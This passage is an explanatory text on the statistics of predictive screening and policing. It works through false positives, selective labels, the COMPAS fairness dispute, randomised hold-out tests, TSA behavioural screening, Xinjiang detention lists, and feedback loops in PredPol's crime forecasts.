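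Nobody outside government had the results needed to settle the argument. Harper (2007) told the Senate in written answers after the hearing that secrecy made it difficult to determine which programs used data mining, let alone whether it worked.

### Screening the same people again

Taipale's main reply was that real systems screen people in stages, which in principle is very effective. A second test of the same quality would reduce the roughly 10,010 people flagged in the million-person example to about 9.8 threats and 100 other people, raising precision to 9 per cent. A third test would leave 9.7 threats and one other person, raising precision to 91 per cent.

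The calculation assumes that the tests make their errors independently, but tests that use the same data seldom do. Officials detained one woman on the Aksu List over four calls from a foreign number, and any further test that relied on her phone records would probably flag her too. If a second test cleared only half of the innocent people flagged by the first, precision would rise only from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. Repeating a test over time has the same weakness, because people's habits persist. Pollanen roughly estimates that a year of daily observations can be worth only about six independent ones.

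Taipale cited modelling research in which two stages of screening, combined with a search for links between people, greatly reduced false positives and missed almost nobody. He acknowledged that real systems needed more study. His example of a useful link was a frequent-flyer number shared with a suspected terrorist. Such a link would be new evidence, but the search for it starts from a known suspect, as Jonas and Harper recommended.

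A human check can serve as an independent test if the officer gathers new evidence and is free to clear people. Xinjiang officials who were ordered to intern anyone they could not clear of suspicion had little such freedom. EU law also relies on human checks when police screen airline passengers' booking data for terrorists and serious criminals. The true accuracy of this screening is secret, but Wernick, Medlar, Söderholm and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, note that even 99.9 per cent accuracy would mean about 500,000 false positives a year across the EU.

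Germany publishes some of the relevant figures. The Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), a government answer to opposition questions, covers 176.9 million passengers, counting frequent flyers more than once. Matches with police databases produced 242,427 cases, and matches with patterns of suspicious travel produced 4,615. Staff checked them all by hand and passed on 100,406, or 41 per cent. About 147,000 cases failed the check, or one for every 1,200 passengers, which is close to the error rate that Wernick and colleagues assumed.

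Most of this screening identifies people and objects already on police lists rather than making predictions. A confirmed case usually means that the passenger or object was the one listed, and 76,204 of the referrals concerned wanted objects. Border officers found 1,556 people wanted for arrest. Only the pattern matches are predictive, and the government gives no separate results for them, although the Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) records 83 patterns in use that October. So even in a democracy whose government answers questions about its screening, the precision of the predictive part is unknown.

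The matching with police lists seems to have improved. An early Bundestag paper described 99.7 per cent of the first 94,098 hits as unusable, while a later one reported that staff confirmed about 20 per cent by 2022. The recent figures group several hits into one case, so the two are not strictly comparable.

Travellers may be more tolerant of false positives than critics expect. From a survey of 1,550 Finns, Wernick and colleagues estimated that the public would accept a false-positive rate of 14.7 per cent in air travel. At German passenger volumes, that would mean wrongly flagging 26 million passengers a year. Finns trust their police more than most people do, and respondents may not have pictured so many people being flagged.

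### Using a ranked short list

An agency with time to investigate only a few people needs to choose well whom to investigate first. Taipale made this point too, borrowing the marketing term "lift" for how much more common the target is on a list than in the general population. Any ordering that beats chance saves some effort. If the agency picked 1,000 people at random from the million, it would have about a 1 per cent chance of including a threat. If it picked them from those the 99 per cent test had flagged, it could expect to include one.

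Taipale's example of a profile in use came from a 1971 court case about hijackers. Only 6 per cent of the passengers the profile selected for intrusive searches were armed. The profile probably helped, since the share of armed passengers overall was presumably much lower. The other 94 per cent could leave after the search.

This is a good reply to the claim that prediction is useless, but its strength depends on what happens to the people on the list. Taipale himself wanted matches to lead only to further investigation, never automatically to serious consequences. A precision of 6 per cent may be tolerable if a flag leads to a search at an airport, but it would be much harder to defend if a flag leads to a year in a camp. Shortening the list also means raising the threshold, so a list short enough to manage may leave out most of the real threats.

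### Widening the target

A government can also raise precision without improving its test, by counting more people as deviant. Suppose it adds those who petition, pray with unofficial imams or use foreign messaging apps, bringing the total to 100,000 of the million people. A test that is still right 99 per cent of the time about both groups now flags 99,000 deviants and 9,000 other people, so its precision is about 92 per cent.

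The number of wrong flags has fallen only slightly, from about 10,000 to 9,000. Precision has risen because flags on another 99,000 people now count as correct. The list has become less useful to an officer still looking for the original ten threats, who are now about one in 11,000 of the people on it, compared with one in 1,000 before. But a report to superiors that gave only the precision would make the change look like a major technical success.

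Counting more people as deviant raises precision even for a weak tool. With COMPAS's likelihood ratio of 4.3, precision would be about 32 per cent if a tenth of the population counted as deviant and 81 per cent if half did. Pollanen warns of a milder version of this effect in American courts, where evaluations often measure rearrest for any offence, which happens to 20 to 30 per cent of defendants. That can make a tool look more useful than it is for predicting violent rearrest, which happens to 2 to 5 per cent.

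Some governments really do want to stop petitioners like the Yangs, so widening the target is not always a trick. Anastasopoulos and Lian's argument from rarity is strong for a state searching for a few organisers or bombers, but much weaker for one that regards a tenth of a population as enemies. The internments in Xinjiang were on that scale, if Zenz's speculative estimate is right. And where the state defines deviance as something its databases already record, such as having WhatsApp on a phone, the police can look it up instead of predicting it, and they will rarely be wrong.

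## Why wrong flags are hard to detect from inside the system

A flag predicting that someone is about to join a riot is much harder to check than a flag for having WhatsApp, because the only direct test is to leave the person alone and wait. If the police detain the person and no riot follows, the officer can believe that the detention worked and the family can believe that nothing was ever going to happen, since everything in the file fits both beliefs.

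### The missing comparison

Statisticians give each person two possible outcomes, only one of which happens. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) uses Yᵢ(d) for the outcome person i would have under decision d. In flagging, Y(0) is what someone would do if the police left them alone, and Y(1) is what they would do if the police detained them or warned them off. Each equals 1 if the person does what the agency fears and 0 if not. A flag is correct when Y(0) = 1. But once the police act, they can observe only Y(1), which is 0 for someone behind a double-locked dormitory door whether or not the flag was correct.

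The effect of a warning is harder to predict than the effect of detention. A warning may deter someone dangerous, have no effect, or push a harmless person into behaviour that looks suspicious, as an official's phone call did to Aylin's mother in Xinjiang. She presumably would not have behaved that way without the call (Y(0) = 0), but she did after it (Y(1) = 1), so her file would look like a correct prediction.

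In the invented example below, an agency screens 1,000 people, flags 100 and detains them all. The useless system picks people no better than chance.

| | Useless system | Accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| **In the official record** | | |
| People flagged and detained | 100 | 100 |
| Incidents among them | 0 | 0 |
| Incidents among the other 900 | 9 | 9 |
| **Not in the record** | | |
| Flagged people who would have acted | 1 | 60 |
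| Precision | 1% | 60% |

An agency cannot tell from the nine incidents which system it has. They could be what remains of 69 with the accurate system, or nearly all of 10 with the useless one. The agency could tell if it knew how many incidents to expect without any flags. The previous year's count is a good estimate of that number only if nothing else has changed, and Xinjiang had also added police stations and checkpoints.

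### Selective labels

A label is the recorded outcome that engineers use to train or test a model. Labels are selective when they exist only for people whom an earlier decision left free to act. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a court learns whether the defendants it releases turn up for trial or commit another crime, but not whether those it jails would have done so.

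*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) defines the recorded outcome as the true outcome multiplied by 1 if the defendant was released and by 0 if the defendant was jailed. Jailed defendants and released defendants who behaved well are therefore both recorded as 0. If an analyst mistook every 0 for good behavior, a model trained on this data would predict that the kind of people judges jail are safe.

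*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) points out that police find out whether someone was carrying contraband only if they search them. An agency that searches everyone it flags can therefore count its wrong flags, but not the people it missed. If it detains everyone it flags, it will see some of its misses but none of its wrong flags. Political police read flagged people's messages, which shows what those people have already said, and also intern them, which hides what they would have done next.

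Hidden errors usually harm someone other than the decision-maker. D'Amour once advised a company that made small loans. Its accounts showed defaults by bad borrowers its loan officers had approved, but it had no repayment data on good borrowers they had refused, and those applicants bore most of the harm. A security agency is in a similar position, since the news will report an attacker it missed but probably not a farmer it wrongly detained.

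### How ProPublica counted false positives

The best-known count of false positives, for the COMPAS risk score, was possible because officials in Broward County had released thousands of the people they scored, and public records showed what happened to them afterwards. In 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 whom the county had assessed before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters matched names and birth dates to court and jail records, with an error in about 4 per cent of a sample they checked. They counted any score above "low" (5 or more out of 10) as a flag, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. For 7,214 people, they had enough follow-up to count how many reoffended and how many did not, among both the flagged and the unflagged.

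| | All defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 45% | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 32.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False-negative rate | 37.4% | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 61% | 63% | 59% |

The figures include 1,282 people whom COMPAS flagged and police did not arrest again. Nobody could produce such a number for Kashgar, where officials reported no flagged person as cleared.

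Even these labels came from a somewhat selective sample. The county used the score mainly to decide whom to hold before trial, so the high scorers who were released may have been people judges had other reasons to trust. If so, high scores would look less accurate in this sample than they were.

ProPublica's data set also wrongly included some rearrested people whose two-year follow-up was not yet over. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that this raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent but hardly affected the false-positive rate. It did inflate precision, because with the lower rearrest rate and the same error rates, about 52 per cent of flags would be correct instead of 61.

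ProPublica found that COMPAS had wrongly flagged Black defendants nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which made the score, "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion of racial bias. It argued in its *Response to ProPublica* that the reporters had chosen statistics that ignored the groups' different base rates, and that the score was equally accurate for both. Police did rearrest similar shares of flagged defendants in each group, 63 per cent of Black defendants and 59 per cent of white ones.

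Northpointe also objected to counting medium scores as flags, but that choice does not explain the gap. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the false-positive rate for Black defendants was three times the rate for white defendants. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also reports a lower likelihood ratio for Black defendants, 1.61 against 2.23, which means that by this measure, which does not depend on the base rate, a flag was weaker evidence about a Black defendant than about a white one.

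### Why several fairness measures cannot all hold

Northpointe wanted equal precision and ProPublica wanted equal error rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that no imperfect score can have both when the groups' base rates differ. The proof follows from rearranging the formula for precision. With p for the base rate:

false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × detection rate

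Suppose that precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 60 per cent in both groups and that the score catches 60 per cent of reoffenders in both. The formula then gives a false-positive rate of 42 per cent for a group with a base rate of 51 per cent, and 26 per cent for a group with a base rate of 39 per cent. Closing that gap requires either letting precision differ between the groups or missing more reoffenders in one of them. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false-positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate would mean missing about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders, if precision were set at the level observed for white defendants.

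Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions: a given score should mean the same chance of reoffending in each group, people who reoffend should have the same average score in each group, and so should people who do not. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate, and all three can nearly hold only if one of those cases is nearly true. The result applies to human judgement as much as to software.

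The proofs do not show which measure matters most. A judge deciding what a score means needs precision, but an innocent person has more reason to care about the false-positive rate, which is their chance of being flagged. An agency that publishes only its precision could therefore report equal treatment while flagging a much larger share of innocent people in one group than in another.

The argument also takes the base rates as given. In Broward County they came from arrests.

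### What a rearrest measures

Whether someone is rearrested depends on what the police do as well as on what the person does. According to official statistics cited by Chouldechova, American police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes in 2015. Some of ProPublica's 1,282 false positives therefore probably reoffended without being caught. Police can also arrest someone who has done nothing, and Chicago's police used arrests that had not led to a conviction when scoring people.

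Many researchers have treated arrests for violence as the most trustworthy arrest data, because officers have less discretion over them than over drug or traffic arrests. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Arrest rates varied widely by place and type of offence. For robbery and assault, police were generally more likely to arrest white offenders than Black offenders, largely because arrest rates were lower in areas with more Black offenders. For murder and rape, the rates for Black and white offenders were similar after the researchers controlled for state.

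That is a reason not to assume that the bias in arrest data always runs in the expected direction. The study covers only incidents known to the police, which limits what the data can correct. Fogliato and colleagues argue that these gaps could make a risk score severely underestimate reoffending in some groups, such as sex offenders.

More data can make wrong flags harder to detect. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that adding a factor such as neighbourhood can improve a model's forecasts of arrest while making its forecasts of crime worse. People who live in a heavily patrolled area are more likely to be arrested, even if where they live has little to do with how they behave. An agency that tests its model only against arrests would see better forecasts and wouldn't detect that the model had become worse at predicting crime.

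A label of dissent is often the authority's own opinion, as when officials called the Yangs' petitioning "abnormal". If an agency flags someone as disloyal and a committee later records the same judgment, the match shows only that two parts of the state agree, and both may well have read the same file.

### Estimating what detained people would have done

Researchers can recover some of the missing outcomes when different officials treat similar people differently. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, did this with bail decisions in New York City. Cases there reach judges more or less by chance, so a lenient judge and a strict one should see similar defendants.

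Suppose that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. A researcher uses an algorithm to pick the 10 riskiest of the lenient judges' 90, who would have been jailed under a stricter policy. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are known because the lenient judges released them. If they commit fewer crimes than the 80 whom the strict judges released, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judges did at the same jailing rate.

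In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without more crime. These figures are estimates because the simulation had to infer outcomes for people whom judges had jailed, using released defendants with similar records. A later study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, described in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, estimated that at least 20 per cent of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. In this case the hidden errors were the judges', and prediction software performed rather well by comparison.

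A judge can see information that the database lacks, such as a defendant's manner in court. If that information influenced who went free, jailed people may differ from released people with the same record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data can then give only a range for a model's error rates, at least for some ways of measuring error. An exact figure requires that no such hidden information mattered and that every kind of person had some chance of release.

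A range can still be useful. If an agency flags 100 people, detains 60, and sees 4 of the other 40 do what it feared, its precision is between 4 and 64 per cent. If it detains all 100, its precision could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent.

Another shortcut is to infer outcomes from agreement between officials. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier methods that assume a case would have turned out badly if several decision-makers consistently rejected it. That assumption may be reasonable for independent judges, but when every official is under orders to intern anyone they cannot clear, agreement shows only that they followed orders.

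A court sometimes forces a release that an agency would never have tried. In 1966 a US Supreme Court ruling led New York to move 967 patients out of maximum-security mental hospitals run by its prison department and into ordinary ones, and later into the community. Two psychiatrists had certified each patient as mentally ill and dangerous. *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence* (Steadman, 2000) reports that about four patients turned out not to be assaultive for each one who was. In an earlier account of the same research, Steadman put the assaultive share at 20 per cent over about four and a half years.

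That figure may underestimate what the patients would have done in freedom, because they spent part of the time in hospital and some assaults go unrecorded. Even so, a precision of around 20 per cent was very different from what the certificates implied, and nobody could have known this while the patients were locked up. Steadman (1980), in *Right Not To Be a False Positive*, noted that most of the early evidence on such predictions came from patients released against psychiatric advice.

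Later researchers also relied less on official records. In one study, they interviewed 939 psychiatric patients every ten weeks after the patients returned to the community, and combined their answers with reports from other people and agency files. This method detects violence that never led to an arrest. It would be much less reliable for detecting disloyalty, since few people would admit disloyalty to an interviewer in a state that punishes it.

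### Random release and hold-out groups

The clearest way to test whether flags are correct is to choose some flagged people at random, called a hold-out group, and take no action against them. For the systems in the table, leaving 20 of the 100 flagged people alone would produce about 12 incidents with the accurate system and probably none with the useless one. Rarer events require larger groups. If an agency left 300 flagged people alone and none of them did anything, it could be about 95 per cent confident that its precision was below 1 per cent.

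An agency unwilling to release anyone at random can instead randomise which cases receive the tool's advice. D'Amour describes a method that Ben-Michael and colleagues developed for bail, in which judges receive a computer's advice in a random half of cases and decide every case themselves. Suppose that judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants in each half, and that 140 of those released without the advice reoffend, compared with 110 of those released with it. Random assignment puts about the same number of would-be reoffenders in each half, so the judges with the advice must have jailed about 30 more of them and about 30 fewer people who would not have reoffended. The method therefore shows how the advice changes the number of people wrongly jailed, but not the total number.

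Even a security agency that detained everyone it flagged could use the same logic to compare two versions of its software. If it used one version on each of two similar populations and detained equal numbers from both, the version with fewer incidents among the people left free would be the better one. This comparison would not show how many of the detainees were harmless.

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) compared its behavioural screening with random selection at airports. Under the behavioural program, which had cost about $900 million by 2013, officers watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception and gave them points. From December 2009 to October 2010, officers at up to 43 airports also screened passengers whom they were supposed to pick at random. The resulting study found that the behavioural method was substantially better at finding people with problems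 such as fraudulent documents. The Government Accountability Office judged the study inconclusive in its audit *Aviation Security* (2013).

The officers knew which passengers they had picked at random and may have searched them less carefully. Passengers picked for their behaviour began the screening with more points, so they needed fewer extra points to reach the threshold for calling the police. At one airport the officers made up their own random numbers, calling out "seven" and choosing the seventh passenger. The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, considered the limitations minimal. The auditors' criticisms seem stronger, at least on arrests, because the police can arrest a passenger only after an officer calls them. The auditors concluded that the share of high-risk passengers among ordinary travellers "remains unknown".

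TSA's routine figures do not show whether officers selected passengers for extra screening any better than chance. Over two years at 49 airports, officers referred about 61,000 passengers, and police arrested 365 of them, or 0.6 per cent, but there was no valid random group to compare that rate with.

### What a security agency could measure

An agency could start testing its flags where a mistake would do the least harm. It could visit a random half of the people flagged for a home visit and compare what the two halves did. If it had more flags than staff, it could investigate them in random order and track what happened among those still waiting. In June 2017, Xinjiang's platform had an unplanned waiting list of 5,508 people whom officials could not yet detain. They were a poor sample, since they included students and people who had moved away, but a record of what they did would have been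 better than nothing.

An agency can check for some errors without knowing outcomes, for example by giving the same file to two officers separately and seeing whether they agree. Frequent disagreement would show that some of their judgments were wrong, although agreement would not prove them right. GAO found that referral rates differed significantly between airports, which suggested that officers were not applying the signs consistently.

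These experiments also assume that one person's outcome does not depend on what the authorities do to someone else, and political policing violates that assumption. Detaining a man may frighten his brother in the hold-out group into silence, or make him angry enough to protest. Randomising whole districts would reduce the problem, though people can still phone relatives in other districts.

Agencies also have practical reasons not to test their flags by releasing some flagged people at random. An official would have to explain an attack by someone released this way, but will probably never have to explain detaining a hundred harmless people. Finding that the software has low precision would also be awkward for whoever bought it.

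### Unknowable, unmeasured and concealed errors

An agency that publishes no error rate may have no way to know it. Nobody can establish what a particular detainee would have done if left free. If officials detain everyone they flag and keep no comparison group, they also cannot estimate how often their flags are wrong overall, even if they improve their record-keeping afterwards.

In other cases the agency could find out whether its flags are wrong but has not done so. By June 2013, TSA had collected some information on 18 of the 40 measures it had listed as necessary for judging its behaviour program. Under its plan, it would need three more years before it could begin to report on effectiveness, and by then the program would have been running nationally for about nine years. The obstacle was mostly TSA's priorities, since passengers were still passing through the airports every day and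 it could have collected the data.

Evidence of wrong flags can be concealed only if someone inside the system already has it. The public version of the TSA audit omits the validation study's findings, which the government considered too sensitive to publish. According to Techdirt's *TSA's $1 Billion 'Behavioral Detection' Program* (2013), even some of the experts the government had appointed to review the study felt hampered by restrictions on access to the data and the final report. Congress received a fuller version, so this was secrecy towards the public more than a cover-up. There can be good reasons to hide the signs that officers look for, but those reasons do not obviously apply to the error rate.

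The Karakax List, a secret file from Xinjiang, is closer to an example of a concealed error. In it, officials noted that one "untrustworthy" internee had no extreme religious thinking. But they need not have counted even this as a mistake, because they could record the release of a harmless person as a success for the training.

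## How a prediction system comes to confirm itself

Some of the records an agency uses to make new predictions exist only because of its earlier ones. An officer who follows a forecast to one street records what happens there, but nobody records what happens on the street the officer would otherwise have visited. Over many rounds, this can become a runaway feedback loop in which predictions determine where officers look, and the resulting records strengthen those predictions regardless of how often incidents actually occur. Nearly all the research on such loops concerns place-based prediction, and much of it builds on a simulation of the patrol software PredPol in Oakland, California.

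### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police records with an estimate of actual crime that did not come from the police. They chose drug use because a federal health survey collects data on it. They combined the survey's 2011 results with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of people with the same demographic make-up as Oakland's residents, to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid over the city. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and the neighbourhoods around International Boulevard. These two areas, whose residents were mostly non-white and low-income, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

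Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police drug records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have picked each square for extra patrols. The algorithm mostly picked squares that were already over-represented in the police records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

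This first run contained no feedback, because the simulated patrols did not affect the records. For a second run, *To predict and serve?* assumes that officers find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sends them, and adds those crimes to the data for later forecasts. The gap between predicted rates in targeted and untargeted squares then grew wider than in the first run. Because the 20 per cent was assumed, the simulation cannot show how Oakland's officers would have behaved, but it does show that the algorithm could not detect that the extra records came from extra patrols.

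One objection is that people do not always take drugs at home, so a map of users' homes is a poor guide to where drug crime happens. Lum and Isaac replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights research group HRDAG, that most drug use takes place indoors and that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing. Drug use in public places probably explains some of the gap between the two maps, but hardly a 200-fold difference. The second run does not depend on the map of users, because the extra crimes police find in targeted squares would distort even perfect starting records.

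PredPol defended its product by saying that it did not forecast drug crime. According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company told reporters that such offences "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". The defence is reasonable, but in making it the company also conceded that police records are a bad basis for forecasting offences that officers find mainly by looking for them.

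### PredPol's formula

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, a group that included PredPol's developers, published the formula behind the software. They adapted it from models of earthquakes, in which each quake makes others nearby more likely for a while. The software divides a city into boxes 150 metres across and estimates the rate of incidents in box n at time t as:

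λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μₙ, is the box's background rate, which the software estimates from the past 365 days of records. The sum adds an amount for each earlier incident i in the box, which happened at time tᵢ. θ is the average number of further incidents that each incident triggers, and ω sets how quickly this effect fades. For example, if a box has a background rate of 0.02 incidents a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day, a new incident immediately raises the rate by 0.03 to 0.05. Ten days later the rate is down to about 0.031. In the field trials, the software ranked all the boxes in a police division and put the top 20 on a map for officers to patrol.

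The formula uses only recorded incidents. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that the police may interrupt a chain of crimes, but this is "unaccounted for by the model". The formula also has no term for how long officers spent in a box. If a patrol comes across a crime, the predicted rate rises by 0.03, as it would after a householder's call. A box that officers watched all week without finding anything looks the same as one that nobody visited. If patrols keep finding crimes in a box, its background rate also rises, and that effect can last for a year.

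### Two areas and one officer

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) reduces the problem to a model simple enough for mathematical proof. In the model, a police station has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains red balls for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B. Each day the station draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the station adds another ball of the same colour. The share of red balls is both the station's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day.

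The model makes an assumption favorable to the police, that the officer finds crime at each area's true rate, with no prejudice and no difference in effort.

Suppose first that the two areas have the same crime rate. The ideal system would eventually send the officer to each area half the time. In the urn, the split instead settles at a random value whose odds depend only on the starting numbers of balls (it follows a beta distribution with those numbers as its parameters). If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If it starts with 30 red balls and 10 black ones, A will get 75 per cent of the visits on average, and usually between 60 and 87 per cent, although it has no more crime than B.

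More historical data fixes the original imbalance more firmly, even though a larger sample normally brings an estimate closer to the truth. In the Oakland records that Ensign and colleagues used, the area with the most drug incidents had 609 and the next had 379. If the true rates in those two areas had been equal, the urn would almost always have settled with 59 to 65 per cent of visits going to the first area, close to its 62 per cent share of the old records. If the station had instead tossed a fair coin each day to decide where to send the officer, it would have learned that the areas were the same.

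Now suppose a visit to A has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11 per cent chance. B's correct share of visits is 11/21, or about 52 per cent. If the visits start evenly split, about 52 per cent of new balls are black, so B's share rises. When it reaches 52 per cent, nearly 55 per cent of new balls are black, so it keeps rising. When it reaches 90 per cent, 91 per cent of new balls are black. The only stable outcome is for B to receive all the visits, and Ensign and colleagues proved that the urn reaches it in the long run with probability 1.

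The shift towards 100 per cent can be extremely slow, however. A rough calculation from the same model, ignoring chance, suggests that B's records would have to grow to about 31 billion times their starting number for its share of visits to rise from 50 to 90 per cent. With rates as close as 10 and 11 per cent, the starting data and early luck would matter far more in any real police force than this long-run shift. The proof does show that nothing in the system moves it back towards the right answer.

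The loop runs faster when the areas' incident rates are further apart or when old records expire, as they do after a year in PredPol. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day, and gave every record a 1 per cent chance of expiring after each round. Within 1,000 days, nearly all police visits were going to the area with the higher rate.

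People can produce the same loop without software, so an agency that scraps its prediction software could still have one. Hübert and Little (2023), in *A Behavioural Theory of Discrimination in Policing*, modelled officers who form their beliefs from crime statistics without properly allowing for how they detect more crime where they police more heavily. In the model, these officers over-police groups that they wrongly think are more criminal, even if they have no hostility towards those groups.

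### Adding incidents that the public reports

Most police forces also receive calls from victims and witnesses, and those calls come from both areas wherever the officer happens to be. Ensign and colleagues added them to the urn by giving a weight to reported incidents and the remaining weight to discovered ones. Let a and b be the true rates in the two areas and w the weight on reported incidents. If the public also reports crime at its true rate, a day adds the following amounts on average:

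| | Added to A's count | Added to B's count |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer visits A** | a | w × b |
| **Officer visits B** | w × a | b |

The area with the officer gets full credit for its crime, and the other gets credit only for what the public reports. Visits settle at the share x for which A's part of the new records is also x. Putting the four amounts into that condition gives:

(1 − w)(b − a)x² + [(1 − w)(a − b) − w(a + b)]x + wa = 0

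For the two Oakland areas, a is 3.69 and b is 2.82, so the busier area should get 3.69/6.51 of the visits, or 56.7 per cent. With half the weight on reported incidents, the equation becomes 0.435x² + 2.82x − 1.845 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.599, so the busier area gets about 59.9 per cent of the visits. The table gives results for other weights, computed from Ensign and colleagues' formula rather than from their simulations.

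| Weight on reported incidents | Busier area's long-run share of visits |
|---|---|
| All | 56.7% |
| Half | 59.9% |
| A tenth | 77.6% |
| A hundredth | 96.9% |
| None | 100% |

With half the weight on public reports, the busier area gets about three percentage points more than it should, a difference few police chiefs would notice. Nearly all the distortion occurs when reports have little weight. This supports PredPol's decision to rely on offences such as burglary. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), which discusses a knife-crime model from West Midlands Police in England, also treats feedback as a bigger problem for offences that officers discover, for example through stop and search.

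Reports also correct an initial imbalance, but slowly if they have little weight. When two areas have equal rates, giving reports any weight eventually splits visits evenly between them. To halve the initial imbalance, the total number of records must grow about threefold if reports have half the weight, and about 45-fold if they have a tenth. If reports have a hundredth of the weight, the total must grow more than a quadrillion-fold, so in practice the imbalance never halves.

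Real software may be more prone to runaway feedback than the urn model. Ensign and colleagues also ran PredPol's model on the Oakland data, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. It seemed vulnerable even when many of the incidents had been reported to police rather than discovered by them.

### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

The figures in the table depend on people reporting the same share of crime everywhere. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tests what happens when reporting rates differ. It uses a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, who were asked whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. Across the city's 19 urban districts, the share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13 to 33 per cent.

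The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched the survey's figures for each district, then deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on the remaining crimes and used it to choose 50 hot spots a day, each a square kilometre. In Usaquén, which had the highest rate of victimisation and the lowest rate of reporting, the model predicted 20.4 per cent of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28 per cent of victims reported, it predicted 126.1 per cent. On average, a square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be chosen as a hot spot.

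The simulated patrols did not affect the data, so none of this involved a feedback loop. The errors came entirely from differences in who called the police. Similarly, if two areas had equal crime but reporting rates of 33 and 13 per cent, a system that relied only on reports would send 72 per cent of patrols to the first. Relying on reports prevents runaway feedback but can leave a large, steady error. In Bogotá the error did not follow class lines, since Usaquén is one of the city's wealthiest districts.

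Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for underreporting by dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the truth, but the model often chose the wrong squares within the district. Scaling up a whole district by one factor cannot show which of its squares had the unreported crimes. Identifying those squares would require a separate survey for each of hundreds of small areas. Most surveys also record where victims live rather than where the crime took place.

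How often people report crime can also depend on policing. Akpinar and colleagues cite research from Milwaukee, where residents of Black neighbourhoods became far less likely to report crime after news of police violence against an unarmed Black man. If heavy policing discourages calls, the records from an area will increasingly consist of what officers find themselves.

### Discarding records from heavily watched areas

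Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction for crimes that officers discover themselves. If the station sends its officer to A 90 per cent of the time, it should discard 90 per cent of the crimes the officer discovers there and 10 per cent of those discovered in B. Suppose both areas have equal crime and the officer discovers a crime on one visit in ten. Over 1,000 days, the officer discovers 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. After the correction, about nine records remain from each area, so the station can see that their crime rates are similar.

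The drawback is that the station throws away 82 of its 100 records. It could instead keep them all and weight each one by 1 divided by the chance of a visit. The 90 records from A then count as 100, and so do the 10 from B. Survey statisticians use this method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, when some people were more likely than others to be in the sample. With either method, the station should correct only discovered incidents, because reported ones didn't depend on where the officer was.

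The correction worked well in simulations, where the urn settled around the right share, 56.7 per cent for the busier of the two Oakland areas. Ensign and colleagues also compared the busiest area, which had 609 past incidents on record, with a randomly chosen one that had 7, and the corrected urn again appeared to reach the right share, 61 per cent. PredPol's forecasts had fluctuated wildly from run to run, but with the correction they fluctuated around the correct values, though they were still noisy. The researchers changed only the data that went into PredPol, so a police force could in principle do the same without the vendor's help.

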